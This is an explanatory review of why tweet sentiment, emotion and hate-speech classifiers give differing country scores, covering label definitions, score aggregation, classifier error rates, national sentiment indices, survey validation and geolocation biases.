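# Why sentiment, emotion and hate-speech classifiers score tweets from different countries differently

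## What the classifiers output and what a country gap can mean

Sentiment, emotion and hate-speech classifiers are programs that sort short texts into classes such as "positive", "angry" or "hateful". Researchers have built many of them from posts on Twitter, which became X in July 2023. Companies use them to track customers' opinions and moderate content, and social scientists use them to estimate the mood or hostility of whole populations. The average results usually differ between countries.

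That difference, whatever its cause, is the country gap. People in one country may really have written angrier posts. The sample may include different users or topics from each country. The classifier may make more mistakes, or different kinds of mistakes, on one country's posts. All of these can contribute to the gap.

### The four tasks

Sentiment classifiers label a post as positive, negative or neutral overall. Much of the English training data comes from SemEval, a recurring set of competitions in language processing. For *SemEval-2017 Task 4*, Rosenthal, Farra and Nakov (2019) had at least five paid online workers rate each new tweet, and gave them "Refugees are facing difficulties" as an example of a weakly negative tweet. However, labellers for *Negativity Spreads Faster* (2022), a study of political tweets from the UK, Spain and Greece, marked tweets that state facts or give news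 as neutral, which would plausibly include the sentence about refugees.

Emotion classification labels a tweet with the feeling of the person who posted it. "Third cancelled train this week and nobody will tell us why" would count as anger. In *SemEval-2018 Task 1*, Mohammad, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues (2018) asked roughly seven workers per tweet which of eleven emotions, if any, described the author's state. They kept an emotion as a label if more than a quarter of the workers chose it. They found the tweets by searching for words such as "frustrated" and "annoyed", so their data contain far more openly expressed emotion than a typical day's tweets.

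Hate-speech classifiers are meant to detect attacks on people for belonging to a group, as in "Immigrants are lazy, every one of them". *Call for Participation SemEval 2019 Task 5* (Patti, 2018) defines hate speech as communication that disparages a person or group on the basis of race, gender, religion or a similar characteristic. The task's data, described in *SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Basile, Bosco and colleagues, 2019), cover only hate against immigrants and women, in English and Spanish. This narrower scope matters for country comparisons because the usual targets of hate vary from place to place.

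Offensive-language classification covers rudeness in general. In *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) counted any profanity, insult or threat as offensive, so "This damn printer ate my essay again" qualifies although it insults nobody. Half of their tweets came from searches for political terms, including "MAGA", "antifa" and "gun control", so much of the material relates to arguments in the United States. Because most tweets are harmless, they deliberately kept the offensive share near 30%.

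The line between hateful and offensive posts differs between datasets. Zampieri and colleagues count an insult to an ethnic group as one kind of offensive post. For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) labelled 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day and used "offensive" only for objectionable posts that are not hateful. Two reports of a country's "offensive share" can therefore measure different things.

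### From a post to a country figure

*TweetEval* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020) combined data for these four tasks and three others into a benchmark, a fixed set of training and test data for comparing classifiers. For the emotion task, it kept only tweets with a single label and only the four most common emotions: anger, joy, sadness and optimism. The emotion data has no neutral class, so a classifier trained on it must divide its score among those four even when a tweet expresses no emotion. *SuperTweetEval* (2023) includes eleven emotions and a neutral class, and splits hate by target, with separate classes for religion and disability, for example.

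Barbieri and colleagues started from RoBERTa, a language model that its developers had pretrained on 160 gigabytes of general text. Pretraining hides words in a text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it computes with, until it predicts the hidden words well. Barbieri and colleagues continued this training on 60 million English tweets. They then fine-tuned the model for each task by adding one layer with an output for each class and adjusting all the parameters on labelled tweets. They used 45,389 labelled tweets for sentiment, 11,916 for offensive language, 9,000 for hate speech and 3,257 for emotion. The hate-speech classifier therefore learns how words are used mostly from unlabelled text, and learns what counts as "hateful" from the 9,000 labelled tweets. Both the unlabelled text and the labelled tweets can include too few posts from a given country.

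Barbieri and colleagues' results also show that a classifier can score much lower on new material even when the task and language stay the same. On tweets held back from the hate-speech training data, the retrained model averaged 77.8 out of 100 on macro F1, a measure that penalises both missed posts and false alarms and weighs the classes equally. On the test tweets it averaged 52.3. They attribute the drop mainly to the two sets coming from different periods, with different topics.

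The running example is a family of models that the Cardiff NLP group publishes as cardiffnlp on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Cardiff NLP's *Sentiment Analysis* page lists 4.26 million downloads for the newer English sentiment model and 1.27 million for the multilingual one. The English model was pretrained on about 124 million tweets from 2018 to 2021 and fine-tuned on the TweetEval sentiment data, according to its Hugging Face description, *Twitter-roBERTa-base for Sentiment Analysis* (2022). The multilingual model, Cardiff NLP's *twitter-xlm-roberta-base-sentiment*, was pretrained on about 198 million tweets and fine-tuned on labelled examples in eight languages.

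For each post the last layer produces one raw number per class, z₁, z₂ and so on. A function called softmax turns these into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

score of class k = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

For "Covid cases are increasing fast!", the English model's scores on Hugging Face are 0.7236 for negative, 0.2287 for neutral and 0.0477 for positive. Each score is the probability the classifier gives to that class. It does not measure strength of feeling, so a mild complaint in plain words can get a higher negative score than a furious one in unfamiliar slang.

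Analysts commonly turn scores into a figure for a country in one of two ways. They can average the scores for a class, or they can put each post in its highest-scoring class (with two classes, the one above a threshold of 0.5) and report the fraction of posts in a given class, called the predicted share. The two methods can give very different results. If every post from one country scores 0.51 for "hateful" and every post from another scores 0.49, the averages differ by 0.02, but the predicted shares are 100% and 0%. Sentiment studies often combine the classes into a single number. *Sentiment of Emojis* (2015) codes negative, neutral and positive as −1, 0 and +1 and takes the mean, so a country whose posts are all neutral gets the same score of 0 as a country whose posts are half positive and half negative.

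Neither averaging nor counting is reliable by default. Moreo and Sebastiani (2020), in *Tweet Sentiment Quantification*, tested both on eleven sets of labelled tweets. They drew 5,775 samples from each set, with mixes of positive, neutral and negative tweets that ranged from one extreme to the other. The average error in a class's estimated share was 0.110 for counting and 0.132 for averaging the scores. Their classifiers were simpler than the cardiffnlp models and their mixes were often more extreme than real ones, so the size of the errors may not carry over. But errors of about that size would be larger than many country gaps.

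### Four meanings of "country"

If a Kenyan student in Toronto tweets in Kenyan English about a footballer in Madrid, and a worker in Manila labels the tweet, it is connected to four countries. Studies of "country bias" differ in which one they use.

A tweet's country can mean where its author is. For their country samples, Tonneau and colleagues used the profile location, the free text in which users say where they are. The student's tweet would count as Canadian under this method. By their labels, 1.7% of tweets from India were hateful, compared with 0.2% of tweets from Kenya.

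What a word means can depend on which national variety of a language the post is in. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a short form of "Pakistani" that is neutral in Pakistan and a racial slur in the UK. Speakers take their variety with them when they move, so an author's location is only a rough guide to what a word means.

A country gap can reflect which people or places the posts mention. In *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) replaced the personal names in 8,891 English tweets with names common in other countries. In their results, "Morocco" refers to English tweets containing a Moroccan name, not to tweets by people in Morocco, many of which will be in Arabic or French.

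*Where the human labellers come from.* This is the hardest of the four to recover. Tonneau and colleagues found that English hate-speech datasets systematically lack information on the origin of both posts and labellers. Using metadata from 50,116 tweets (8% of the English posts they surveyed), they showed that authors in the United States and the UK are heavily over-represented relative to those countries' share of the world's English speakers.

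Much of the confusion in this literature comes from mixing these up. Researchers cite a finding about names as evidence about users abroad, or treat a difference between authors' locations as a difference in dialect. Each effect may be real, but they call for different remedies. For example, adding labelled posts in Nigerian English will not necessarily change how a classifier scores posts containing a Nigerian surname.

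### How different causes produce the same output

Take one class, say "negative", and one country. Call the true share p: the fraction of posts that belong in the class according to a stated human labelling standard. Call the predicted share q. The true positive rate (TPR) is the fraction of posts belonging in the class that the classifier puts there, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of all other posts that it puts there too. Then

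q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

The first product is the posts rightly in the class and the second is the posts wrongly in it. Moreo and Sebastiani give the general version for any number of classes, which follows from the law of total probability. *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Quantification* (2019) has the two-class version, solved for p. Here are three invented countries with 1,000 posts each:

| Country | True share p | TPR | FPR | Rightly in class | Wrongly in class | Predicted share q |
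|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.300 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 240 | 70 | 0.310 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 210 | 175 | 0.385 |
| C | 0.407 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 326 | 59 | 0.385 |

The true share of negative posts is the same in A and B, so the whole 7.5-point gap between them comes from the classifier. The measured gap between A and C is also 7.5 points, but it understates a real difference of 10.7 points. When error rates are equal across countries, the measured gap is the real gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is 0.70 here. An analyst who has only the last column cannot tell B from C, and collecting a million more posts would only make the estimate of 0.385 more precise.

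Equal predicted shares don't show that the classifier works equally well in both countries. A country with p = 0.30, a true positive rate of 0.66 and a false positive rate of 0.16 has a predicted share of 0.31, the same as A, although the classifier misses more of its negative posts and wrongly labels more of its other posts as negative. Rosenthal and colleagues note that opposite errors can compensate for each other when only the totals count. This can happen in one country but not in another.

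These problems are worse for rare classes. Suppose a classifier with a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.02 ran on tweets with the hate-speech shares that Tonneau and colleagues measured, 1.7% for India and 0.2% for Kenya. The predicted shares would be about 3.3% and 2.2%, so India's share would appear to be about 1.5 times Kenya's instead of more than eight times. If the false positive rate were 0.035 for Kenya alone, Kenya's predicted share would be about 3.7%, higher than India's. Average scores have the same problem because the same equation holds for them, with the mean score of posts that belong in the class replacing the true positive rate and the mean score of the other posts replacing the false positive rate.

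Real differences between countries are still plausible. In the labelled data behind *Negativity Spreads Faster*, 49% of the English tweets were positive and 26% negative, while negative was the largest class in both the Spanish and the Greek tweets. People assigned those labels, so the difference doesn't come from classifier error, but the figures apply only to the political tweets in the sample.

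### Classifier bias

Classifier bias here means a difference between countries in how the classifier treats posts that deserve the same label. It affects B relative to A, but not C. The definition compares posts with the same label because error rates can also differ between countries simply because the mix of posts does. Suppose a sentiment classifier mistakes 15% of neutral posts and 2% of negative posts for positive in every country. Its false positive rate for "positive" is 12.4% where neutral posts make up four fifths of the non-positive posts, and 4.6% where they make up one fifth.

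Unequal treatment does occur, and not only between countries. Mohammad and colleagues ran the systems entered in their competition on sentences compiled to test for race and gender bias. Most consistently gave higher scores to sentences involving one race or one gender.

The definition assumes that people agree on the correct label, which they may not. Suppose a classifier marks a tweet from Lahore as hateful because it contains the short form of "Pakistani". By the usage of the tweet author's country, this is a false positive, and a run of such errors would be bias against Pakistani users. A British labeller might call the tweet hateful, which would make the same output a correct detection. The true share of hateful tweets, the true positive rate and the false positive rate therefore all depend on who does the labelling. Tonneau and colleagues gave all their labellers the same written guidelines,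 which makes the countries comparable under that standard. Labellers themselves often disagree about whether it is the right standard for each country.

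## How national sentiment scores are built and what they have shown

Several research groups publish sentiment scores for whole countries. The most extensive set is the Twitter Sentiment Geographical Index, which Chai, Kakkar and colleagues built from 4.3 billion tweets (*Twitter Sentiment Geographical Index Dataset*, 2023). It has daily scores for cities, counties, states and 164 countries.

### From a tweet to a daily country score

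The tweets come from an archive at Harvard University that keeps only posts with a geotag, a location that the user's device attaches or the user picks from a list of places. About 1–2% of tweets have a geotag. Coverage starts in 2019. In 2021 the United States supplied 24% of the tweets, Brazil 14% and Japan 9%.

Before scoring a tweet, Chai and colleagues delete web addresses and emojis, replace user names with a standard marker and cut everything after the 52nd word, which shortens about one tweet in a hundred. They delete emojis because emojis had already been removed from the English tweets they trained on. "Back in Lagos" therefore gets the same score whether it appears with a heart or a crying face.

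The remaining text goes into a multilingual version of Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings should get similar numbers, even in different languages. A classifier trained only on labelled English sentences can therefore score Spanish ones. The model covers more than 50 languages, though not equally well.

The classifier is a small neural network with four layers. Chai and colleagues trained it on Sentiment140, a set of 1.6 million English tweets. Its creators labelled the tweets automatically, counting those with a happy emoticon as positive and those with a sad one as negative, then deleted the emoticons. The network learned from 80% of these tweets and classified 83% of the rest correctly. That figure measures how often it predicts whether the deleted emoticon was happy or sad, which can differ from how a human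 would read the tweet. A much simpler classifier that only counts words reached 79% on the same tweets, so the language model adds little for English. Its main benefit is that it allows the classifier to score tweets in the other languages.

The network has two outputs, positive and negative. Softmax turns them into scores, and the index keeps the positive one. There is no neutral class, so even "Bridge closed until 6 pm" gets a score between 0 and 1. A country's daily score is the mean over all its tweets that day, with tweets that express no feeling counting as much as those that do. The worldwide mean stayed around 0.6 in 2020 and 2021, with a drop when the pandemic began. Because many tweets express no feeling, a mean of 0.6 does not imply that 60% of tweets were happy.

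Averaging over tweets also gives frequent posters more weight. Chai and colleagues tried averaging within each user first. The resulting scores correlated with the simple tweet averages at 0.996 for the world and 0.910 for countries, the lowest correlation among the four geographical levels they checked. Frequent posters therefore affect country scores somewhat more than the global trend.

### Accuracy by language

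Chai and colleagues tested the classifier on tweets in 15 languages that people had labelled as positive, neutral or negative. They left out the neutral tweets because the classifier has no neutral class. Overall accuracy was 71.4%.

| Language | Accuracy (%) | Share of geotagged tweets in 2021 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 79.6 | not given |
| English | 78.6 | 38.66 |
| Slovak | 77.2 | not given |
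| Hungarian | 75.5 | 0.06 |
| Bosnian | 74.7 | not given |
| German | 74.5 | 0.77 |
| Slovenian | 72.4 | 0.05 |
| Bulgarian | 72.1 | 0.02 |
| Polish | 71.7 | 0.41 |
| Russian | 71.3 | 0.82 |
| Albanian | 69.2 | not given |
| Spanish | 67.9 | 12.42 |
| Swedish | 67.7 | 0.20 |
| Serbian | 63.4 | 0.04 |
| Portuguese | 57.9 | 13.45 |

Accuracy is lowest for Portuguese, not far above the 50% expected by chance, and Portuguese is the main language of the index's second-largest source of tweets. Average accuracy weighted by each language's share of tweets is 72.2%, but English accounts for most of that. Without English, the average is about 63.5%.

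The classifier accounts for only part of the spread in accuracy. Speakers of Croatian, Bosnian and Serbian can understand each other, yet accuracies for the three languages range from 63.4% to 79.6%. The tweets for these languages probably differ in topic or in how carefully people labelled them. Similar differences may partly explain the low Portuguese figure.

Uneven accuracy still has a large effect on country comparisons, because any real change in the share of positive tweets is multiplied in the predicted share by the difference between the true and false positive rates (TPR − FPR). If the test sets had equal numbers of positive and negative tweets, that factor would be twice the accuracy minus one, or 0.57 for English and 0.16 for Portuguese. A real rise of 10 points would then raise the predicted share by 5.7 points in English but only 1.6 points in Portuguese. These numbers are rough,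 because the test sets were surely not exactly balanced, but a change in mood that would show clearly in the index for Britain could be mostly missing from the index for Brazil.

The test by Chai and colleagues included no Japanese, Arabic, Indonesian, Turkish or Hindi, which together made up about a fifth of the geotagged tweets they sampled in early 2023. For many countries, including Japan and Saudi Arabia, it therefore gives not even a rough estimate of how accurate the scores are.

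Chai and colleagues are careful to call the result "expressed sentiment", although they also say it has implications for well-being. They list comparison across countries among the index's advantages, though they don't rank countries in the paper. But in their notes for users, they recommend looking at local variation over time instead of absolute values, because people tend to geotag happy occasions. The accuracy figures are a second reason to do this.

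### Three studies that did compare countries

Poblete, Garcia and colleagues (2011), in *Do All Birds Tweet the Same?*, made one of the earliest large comparisons. They picked the ten most active countries, used profile locations to identify 4.7 million users there, and collected the 5.27 billion tweets those users posted in 2010. They measured happiness with ANEW, a list of 1,034 English words that people had rated from 1 (unhappy) to 9 (happy), and with a Spanish adaptation. A country's score was the average rating of all the listed words in its tweets, counting repeats.

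The averages were between 5 and 7, and Brazil had the highest in almost every month. Poblete and colleagues noted that this was odd, since they had scored no Portuguese tweets. Brazil's English score came from the 9% of its tweets that were in English, whose writers are unlikely to be typical Brazilians. Its Spanish score is even harder to interpret, because the language-identification software had mislabeled many Portuguese and Spanish tweets as Italian or Catalan, so some of Brazil's "Spanish" tweets may well have been Portuguese.

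Poblete and colleagues attributed the gap between countries to how people use Twitter, and did not conclude that Brazilians were happier. They argued that people in some countries use it to chat with friends, which produces cheerful language, while people in the United States use it more to pass on news. On average, 33% of an American user's tweets contained a link, compared with 19% in Brazil and 15% in Indonesia. The explanation is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests. The researchers name Brazil as a country where happy language goes together with mutual following, but in their own figures Brazil has the lowest rate of mutual following of the ten countries, at 13.5%. Japan has the highest, at 32%.

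Ten years later, much better classifiers were available. For *TBCOV*, Imran, Qazi and Ofli (2021) collected just over two billion tweets about COVID-19, posted between February 2020 and March 2021, with more than 800 keywords in many languages. They labelled them with XLM-T, the multilingual model from Cardiff NLP. It put 52.3% of the tweets in the negative class, 33.8% in neutral and 13.9% in positive. Imran and colleagues then located the tweets, mostly from user profiles, and gave each country a score between −1 and 1:

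country score = (scores of tweets labelled positive or neutral − scores of tweets labelled negative) / number of tweets

The formula counts neutral tweets as if they were positive. Suppose one country's tweets are 10% positive, 60% neutral and 30% negative, and another's are 40%, 10% and 50%. If the classifier is equally confident about every tweet, the first country scores much higher. With the more common coding of −1, 0 and +1, the second scores slightly higher. A country whose health ministry and newspapers post a lot of plain case numbers can therefore appear positive on the TBCOV map. The formula's worldwide score is close to zero, although negative tweets outnumbered positive ones by almost four to one.

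On the map, nearly every country is negative. The United States, Canada and Australia range from moderately to strongly negative, while Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates are strongly positive, which Imran and colleagues call surprising. Neutral tweets can't fully explain this difference. In the breakdown by language, positive was the most common label for Arabic in almost every week, while negative was the most common for Spanish, Portuguese and French. The contrast between the Gulf states and other countries is therefore also one between Arabic and other languages. The map would look the same whether people in the Gulf wrote more hopefully about the pandemic or the model labeled ordinary Arabic phrasing as positive.

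Human labels for a few hundred Arabic tweets would have helped to settle this. Imran and colleagues checked their location, account type and gender labels against known answers, but not their sentiment labels. They still treat the results as public sentiment and suggest that governments could use such data to learn about reactions to lockdowns and vaccination.

The Gross National Happiness index takes a third approach, using software to translate tweets into English when its word lists don't cover their language. *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* (Greyling and Rossouw, 2024) describes how the index works for ten countries. The project collects original tweets from within a rectangle around each country and, after any translation, uses a word list to label each tweet positive, neutral or negative. An equation then converts the labels to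 a scale from 0 to 10, with 5 as neutral.

In early 2020, before each country's first COVID-19 case, the Netherlands had the highest average at 7.73, followed by Great Britain (7.17), New Zealand (7.14), Australia (7.09), Germany (7.08), Belgium (6.98), France (6.66), Spain (6.40), Italy (6.39) and South Africa (6.32). Greyling and Rossouw recalculated the index with two other word lists, and the results correlated with the original at 0.88 and 0.82. This suggests that the choice of list has little effect on the index, but it can't reveal translation problems because they applied all three lists to the same translated text.

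Greyling and Rossouw interpret the index as the "evaluative mood" of a country's citizens. They acknowledge that Twitter users don't represent the population but argue that the size of the sample limits the bias. A larger sample of the same users doesn't reduce this bias; it only gives a more precise figure for those users. Their main finding is that happiness fell after the first lockdowns and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and recovered within two to three weeks. This could be right even if the ranking of countries is meaningless, because their regressions give each country its own constant, which absorbs any fixed difference between, say, the Netherlands and Italy, whether it comes from mood, translation or sampling.

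### Checking the scores against surveys

The most detailed check covers only the United States. In *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (2020), Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues compared over a billion English tweets with 1.73 million answers to Gallup surveys from 1,208 counties. They used several methods to score how positive each county's tweets were, then correlated the scores with how satisfied and happy residents said they were.

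Scores from some of the most widely used word lists correlated with county surveys of life satisfaction in the wrong direction. People were less satisfied with life in counties where residents more often used words from the positive list of LIWC, a popular word-counting program (r = −0.21). LabMT, a list of about 10,000 common words that online workers rated for happiness, did worse still (r = −0.27). ANEW, the list behind Brazil's high score in 2011, also had a negative correlation. Classifiers trained on whole sentences or people's posts all correlated with the surveys in the expected direction. The highest correlations, from 0.51 to 0.64, came from models that Jaidka and colleagues trained to predict the county survey results directly, which gave those models the advantage of learning from the same kind of data they were tested on.

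A few words caused much of the error. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of the positive LIWC words in the tweets, and all three were more common in counties with lower incomes and lower well-being. LIWC counts "lol" as positive emotion, but people also use it for irony, flirting or sympathy, as in "lol my car got towed again". The misleading positive words were especially frequent in the South and Southeast. The word counts reflected regional habits of speech that happened to be associated with poverty. The reverse happened with words such as "frustrating" and "dangerous", which are on the negative list but appeared more in happier counties, probably because older and better-educated people use them more.

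Removing the worst words helped a little. Dropping three from LIWC's positive list raised its correlation with reported happiness from −0.13 to 0.13, and dropping fifteen from LabMT raised its correlation from −0.07 to 0.16.

Life satisfaction in these counties is correlated with income and education (r = 0.59), and most of its correlations with language shrank once Jaidka and colleagues controlled for both. Words like "mortgages" and "taxes" predict a satisfied county because they indicate a prosperous one. A model can learn such associations and predict survey results well without detecting much emotion. Among 2,321 Facebook users, where such regional patterns matter less, the correlations between the learned models' scores and users' own answers were all below 0.25.

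Results from other countries are mixed. *Towards Well-Being Measurement with Social Media Across Space, Time and Cultures* (Kjell, Giorgi and colleagues, 2023), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, reviews several. In Austria, daily sentiment in more than 500,000 tweets correlated at 0.63 with the mood that a newspaper's readers reported, but the comparison covered only about 20 days and the plausible range is wide (0.26 to 0.84). In the UK, joy in tweets correlated at 0.55 with happiness in YouGov surveys over eight months. In Turkey, a word-list index of 35 million tweets did not correlate significantly with well-being surveys across provinces.

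In *The voice of Twitter*, Smetanin and Komarov (2022) compared 10.9 million Russian-language tweets with monthly telephone surveys in Russia. Several versions of their index correlated with the surveys at 0.47 to 0.55 over 20 months scattered between 2014 and 2021. Their classifier had a separate class for greetings, thanks and congratulations, because people often write these out of politeness. Most sentiment classifiers have no such class and would count a polite "Happy birthday" as positive.

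### Why this doesn't validate comparisons between countries

All of these correlations are within a single country or language. It is tempting to conclude that if a method tracks surveys in the United States, and also in Austria, then it can tell whether Americans are happier than Austrians. This doesn't follow. Suppose that the average score in a country depends on mood like this:

average score = a + b × mood

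Here a is the score the country would get at a mood of zero, and b is how much the score changes with mood. Both can differ between countries. A country will have a higher a if its people congratulate each other a lot, or if the classifier tends to label its neutral posts as positive. The equation for predicted shares has the same form, with the true share in place of mood, FPR as a and TPR − FPR as b.

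In a hypothetical example, the average score in each of two countries equals a + b × happiness, and b is 0.02 in both. In the first, a is 0.50 and people rate their happiness at 7 out of 10, so the average score is 0.64. In the second, a is 0.58 and people rate their happiness at 5, so the average score is 0.68. The less happy country scores higher because its a is larger. This could happen even if scores in both countries correlated perfectly with mood from month to month, since adding a constant doesn't change a correlation.

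The county study is better evidence than a time series because it compares places. Yet even though those places share a language, a national media and a survey, familiar word lists ranked them in reverse order. The models that did well learned how prosperous and satisfied Americans write, and there is no reason to expect "mortgages" or "lol" to have the same associations in India or Nigeria. Kjell and colleagues also cite research showing that people tend to post in line with the emotions their culture values. If so, some of the gap between countries may reflect what people think they ought to express, even when every tweet is classified correctly.

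Direct tests across countries are rare. Kjell and colleagues mention a review of 45 studies that used social media to assess well-being, 42 of which looked at only one language. One exception is *A year of pandemic* (2023), in which Sarracino, Greyling and colleagues tested the Gross National Happiness index. According to Greyling and Rossouw's summary, the index ranked the ten countries similarly to the World Happiness Report and to Eurobarometer, a regular survey of European public opinion. Sarracino and colleagues conclude that such data can usefully supplement traditional tools.

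This is the best support so far for reading a country gap as a difference in happiness, but it covers only ten countries, and their order could also reflect how well the method handles each language. France, Spain and Italy, where most people speak a Romance language, score lowest of the European countries in the index. Belgium, where people speak Dutch and French, comes just above them, and the Netherlands is at the top. The ranking could look much the same if translation from French, Spanish and Italian lost some positive wording, or if the word lists suited translated Dutch better. South Africa's score supports the index, because many of its users tweet in English, yet it scores 0.77 below Australia, while Australia, New Zealand and Great Britain are all within 0.08 of each other. However, South Africans also tweet in other languages, and their English differs from Australian English.

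## How posts are assigned to countries and which posts are missed

Before comparing countries, researchers must assign each post to one. They can use coordinates from the user's phone, a place the user tagged in the post, the location in the user's profile, or a guess based on what the user writes and who they know. Each method covers different users, and most posts have no reliable location.

### Coordinates and places

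Twitter used to let users attach their phone's exact coordinates to a tweet, but announced in June 2019 that it would remove the option. The coordinates on a tweet don't always show where the user was, because many did not come from the phone. Kruspe, Rode-Hasinger and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Twitter geolocations*, found that most tweets with coordinates came from Instagram. Instagram users can choose a location anywhere in the world, so someone at home in Leeds can post a holiday photo with coordinates in Bali.

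Users can still tag a nearby venue or neighbourhood, or a whole city or country. Twitter stores the place's name, its country code and a bounding box, which is a rectangle around the place. When a tweet has a place but no coordinates, the sentiment index by Chai and colleagues assigns it to the country that contains the centre of the box. This works well for cities but can fail for whole countries. For example, the centre of a rectangle around Croatia lies in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The error should be rare, because most tagged places are cities. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Geotagging Behavior on Twitter* (Huang and Carley, 2019) reports that 83% of the tweets in its sample with a place but no coordinates were tagged with a city. Analysts can avoid the error by using the country code instead.

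Estimates of the share of tweets with either kind of geotag vary. Huang and Carley found geotags on 2.3% of 41 billion tweets. In *Just Another Day on Twitter* (2023), Pfeffer, Matter and colleagues collected all 375 million tweets from 24 hours in September 2022 and found geotags on 0.5%. About half of the 375 million were retweets, which can't carry a geotag, so the rate among the rest was about 1%.

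Some geotagged tweets come from spam and automated accounts. Tsou and Zhang (2017), in *Identifying Data Noises, User Biases, and System Errors in Geo-tagged Twitter Messages*, classed 29% of geotagged tweets in San Diego and 53% in Columbus, Ohio, as noise from such accounts. They also found that 1% of active users could produce 16% of geotagged tweets.

### Profile locations

More users have a profile location, but they can write anything there. Huang and Carley looked up the profile locations of 20 million users in a public database of place names. They recognised 41%, while 39% were empty and the rest contained other text, such as "in your heart". In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used Google's geocoder, which matches text to places, for the 2022 snapshot. They could assign a country to only about a quarter of users,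 so they consider their country samples less representative than their language samples. The hate-speech shares for India and Kenya therefore describe only users who gave a usable location.

"Georgia" can mean the country or the US state, and a geocoder's first or most confident match is not always the best one. Shah, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Spatiotemporal Factors Associated With Sentiment on Twitter*, got better results by ignoring their geocoder's confidence scores and taking the first match that was a city, county, country or similar area.

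Even a correctly matched profile location may not be where the user lives. Sloan and Morgan (2015), in *Who Tweets with Their Location?*, point out that people may list where they were born or a place they identify with. If a Kenyan student in Toronto still listed Nairobi, their tweets would be assigned to Kenya.

The evidence on the accuracy of profile locations is mixed. Huang and Carley compared the profile locations of 2.7 million users with the nearest place each had tagged. The two were within 100 miles of each other for only 59% of users, although many of the others were probably still in the right country. Pavalanathan and Eisenstein (2015), in *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data*, found that profile locations and GPS coordinates agreed in the overwhelming majority of cases, but they studied only the ten largest US metropolitan areas and accepted only standard city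 names, with or without the state. These strict criteria reduce errors but exclude people who write "ATL" for Atlanta, who may also use less standard English in their tweets.

Random errors in country labels make countries' average scores more alike. If 10% of the posts assigned to each of two countries really come from the other, a difference of 0.10 in average score shrinks to 0.08, assuming the misplaced posts are typical of the country they come from. Posts from accounts abroad that pose as American to join political arguments are not typical, and could make the United States look angrier than it is.

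### Guessing from text and contacts

A program can learn from geotagged tweets which words are typical of a place, then use them to guess where other users live. This method could cover anyone who has posted enough. Pavalanathan and Eisenstein tested it on their ten metropolitan areas and found that it worked best for men over 40, who often mention sports teams and other local names.

Other programs estimate a user's location from the locations of their contacts. But people who don't geotag tend to know others who don't, so the users whose locations most need estimating have fewer contacts with known locations. In Huang and Carley's data, 37% of the followers of geotagging users also geotagged, compared with 23% of the followers of other users.

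Guessing users' countries from their text can exaggerate classifier bias. If a program recognises Nigerians by their slang, it will leave out Nigerians who write like Americans, or count them as American. The Nigerian sample will then contain more slang than Nigerian tweets in general, so a classifier that misreads the slang will show a larger gap between countries' scores than it would on a representative sample.

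### Who adds a location

A low rate of geotagging biases a country's average only when the people who geotag write differently from those who don't. The largest known difference is in the language they use. Sloan and Morgan checked who geotagged in a 1% sample of tweets from April 2015. Huang and Carley looked through up to 3,200 tweets per user, so they found many more people who had geotagged at least once. The table also gives Tonneau and colleagues' figures for each language's share of original tweets in the 2022 snapshot.

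| Language | Share of original tweets, 2022 (%) | Users with a geotag, April 2015 sample (%) | Users with a geotag, longer history (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27.6 | 3.3 | 30.2 |
| Japanese | 20.9 | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Spanish | 6.7 | 4.4 | 33.4 |
| Arabic | 6.6 | 0.9 | 12.9 |
| Portuguese | 5.4 | 5.9 | 35.9 |
| Indonesian | 2.9 | 7.0 | 42.5 |
| Korean | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Turkish | 2.2 | 8.3 | 33.8 |

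The two studies largely agree on which groups geotag most and least. These differences are visible in the 2022 snapshot, where Japan supplied only 8% of geotagged tweets although more than a fifth of original tweets were in Japanese. Brazil supplied 11%, about twice the share of tweets in Portuguese.

These differences also affect the average score within a single country. If 70% of a Gulf state's users wrote in Arabic and 30% in English, and both groups geotagged at the 2015 rates in the table, about 61% of the users with a geotag would write in English. The country's average would then depend mostly on how the classifier scores English.

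The findings on age and gender are less clear. Pavalanathan and Eisenstein estimated both from first names, using US birth records. Users with GPS coordinates were on average about two years younger than users located by their profiles, were slightly more often women (51.5% compared with 49.3%), and used local slang about one and a half times as often. Sloan and Morgan found instead that users who geotagged were 0.8 years older than those who didn't, and that men were very slightly more likely to geotag than women. But they could estimate age for only 0.2% of users, and they compared geotaggers with everyone else instead of with people who share their location in another way. The age and gender differences are small in both studies, and neither study shows whether they vary by country.

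Even a complete set of tweets would not represent a country's population. Sloan and Morgan summarise earlier work showing that Twitter users in the UK are younger than the population and more often have lower managerial or professional jobs. Users in other countries may differ from the population in other ways. Tweets also come disproportionately from a few very active accounts. On the day Pfeffer and colleagues studied, 0.44% of active accounts posted half of all tweets.

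### Collecting posts by keyword

Many researchers collect only posts that contain certain words. *Hate Lingo* (2018) built one dataset from tweets that contained phrases from Hatebase, a database of hateful expressions, mentioned another account and included a word such as "you". Labellers judged 97.8% of a sample of these tweets to be hate speech. *HATEDAY*, by Tonneau and colleagues, used random samples and found that less than 2% of posts were hateful in every language and country it covered. Keyword searches are practical for finding training examples, but the share of hateful posts they return depends on the search terms.

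The same search terms can also select different people in different countries. A list of British slurs will match much of the hate speech in Britain but little of it in Kenya. During a petrol shortage in Lagos, a search for "fuel" will return tweets from drivers stuck in queues, while in Norway it might return mostly motoring news. The Nigerian tweets would be angrier even if Nigerians in general were no angrier than Norwegians.

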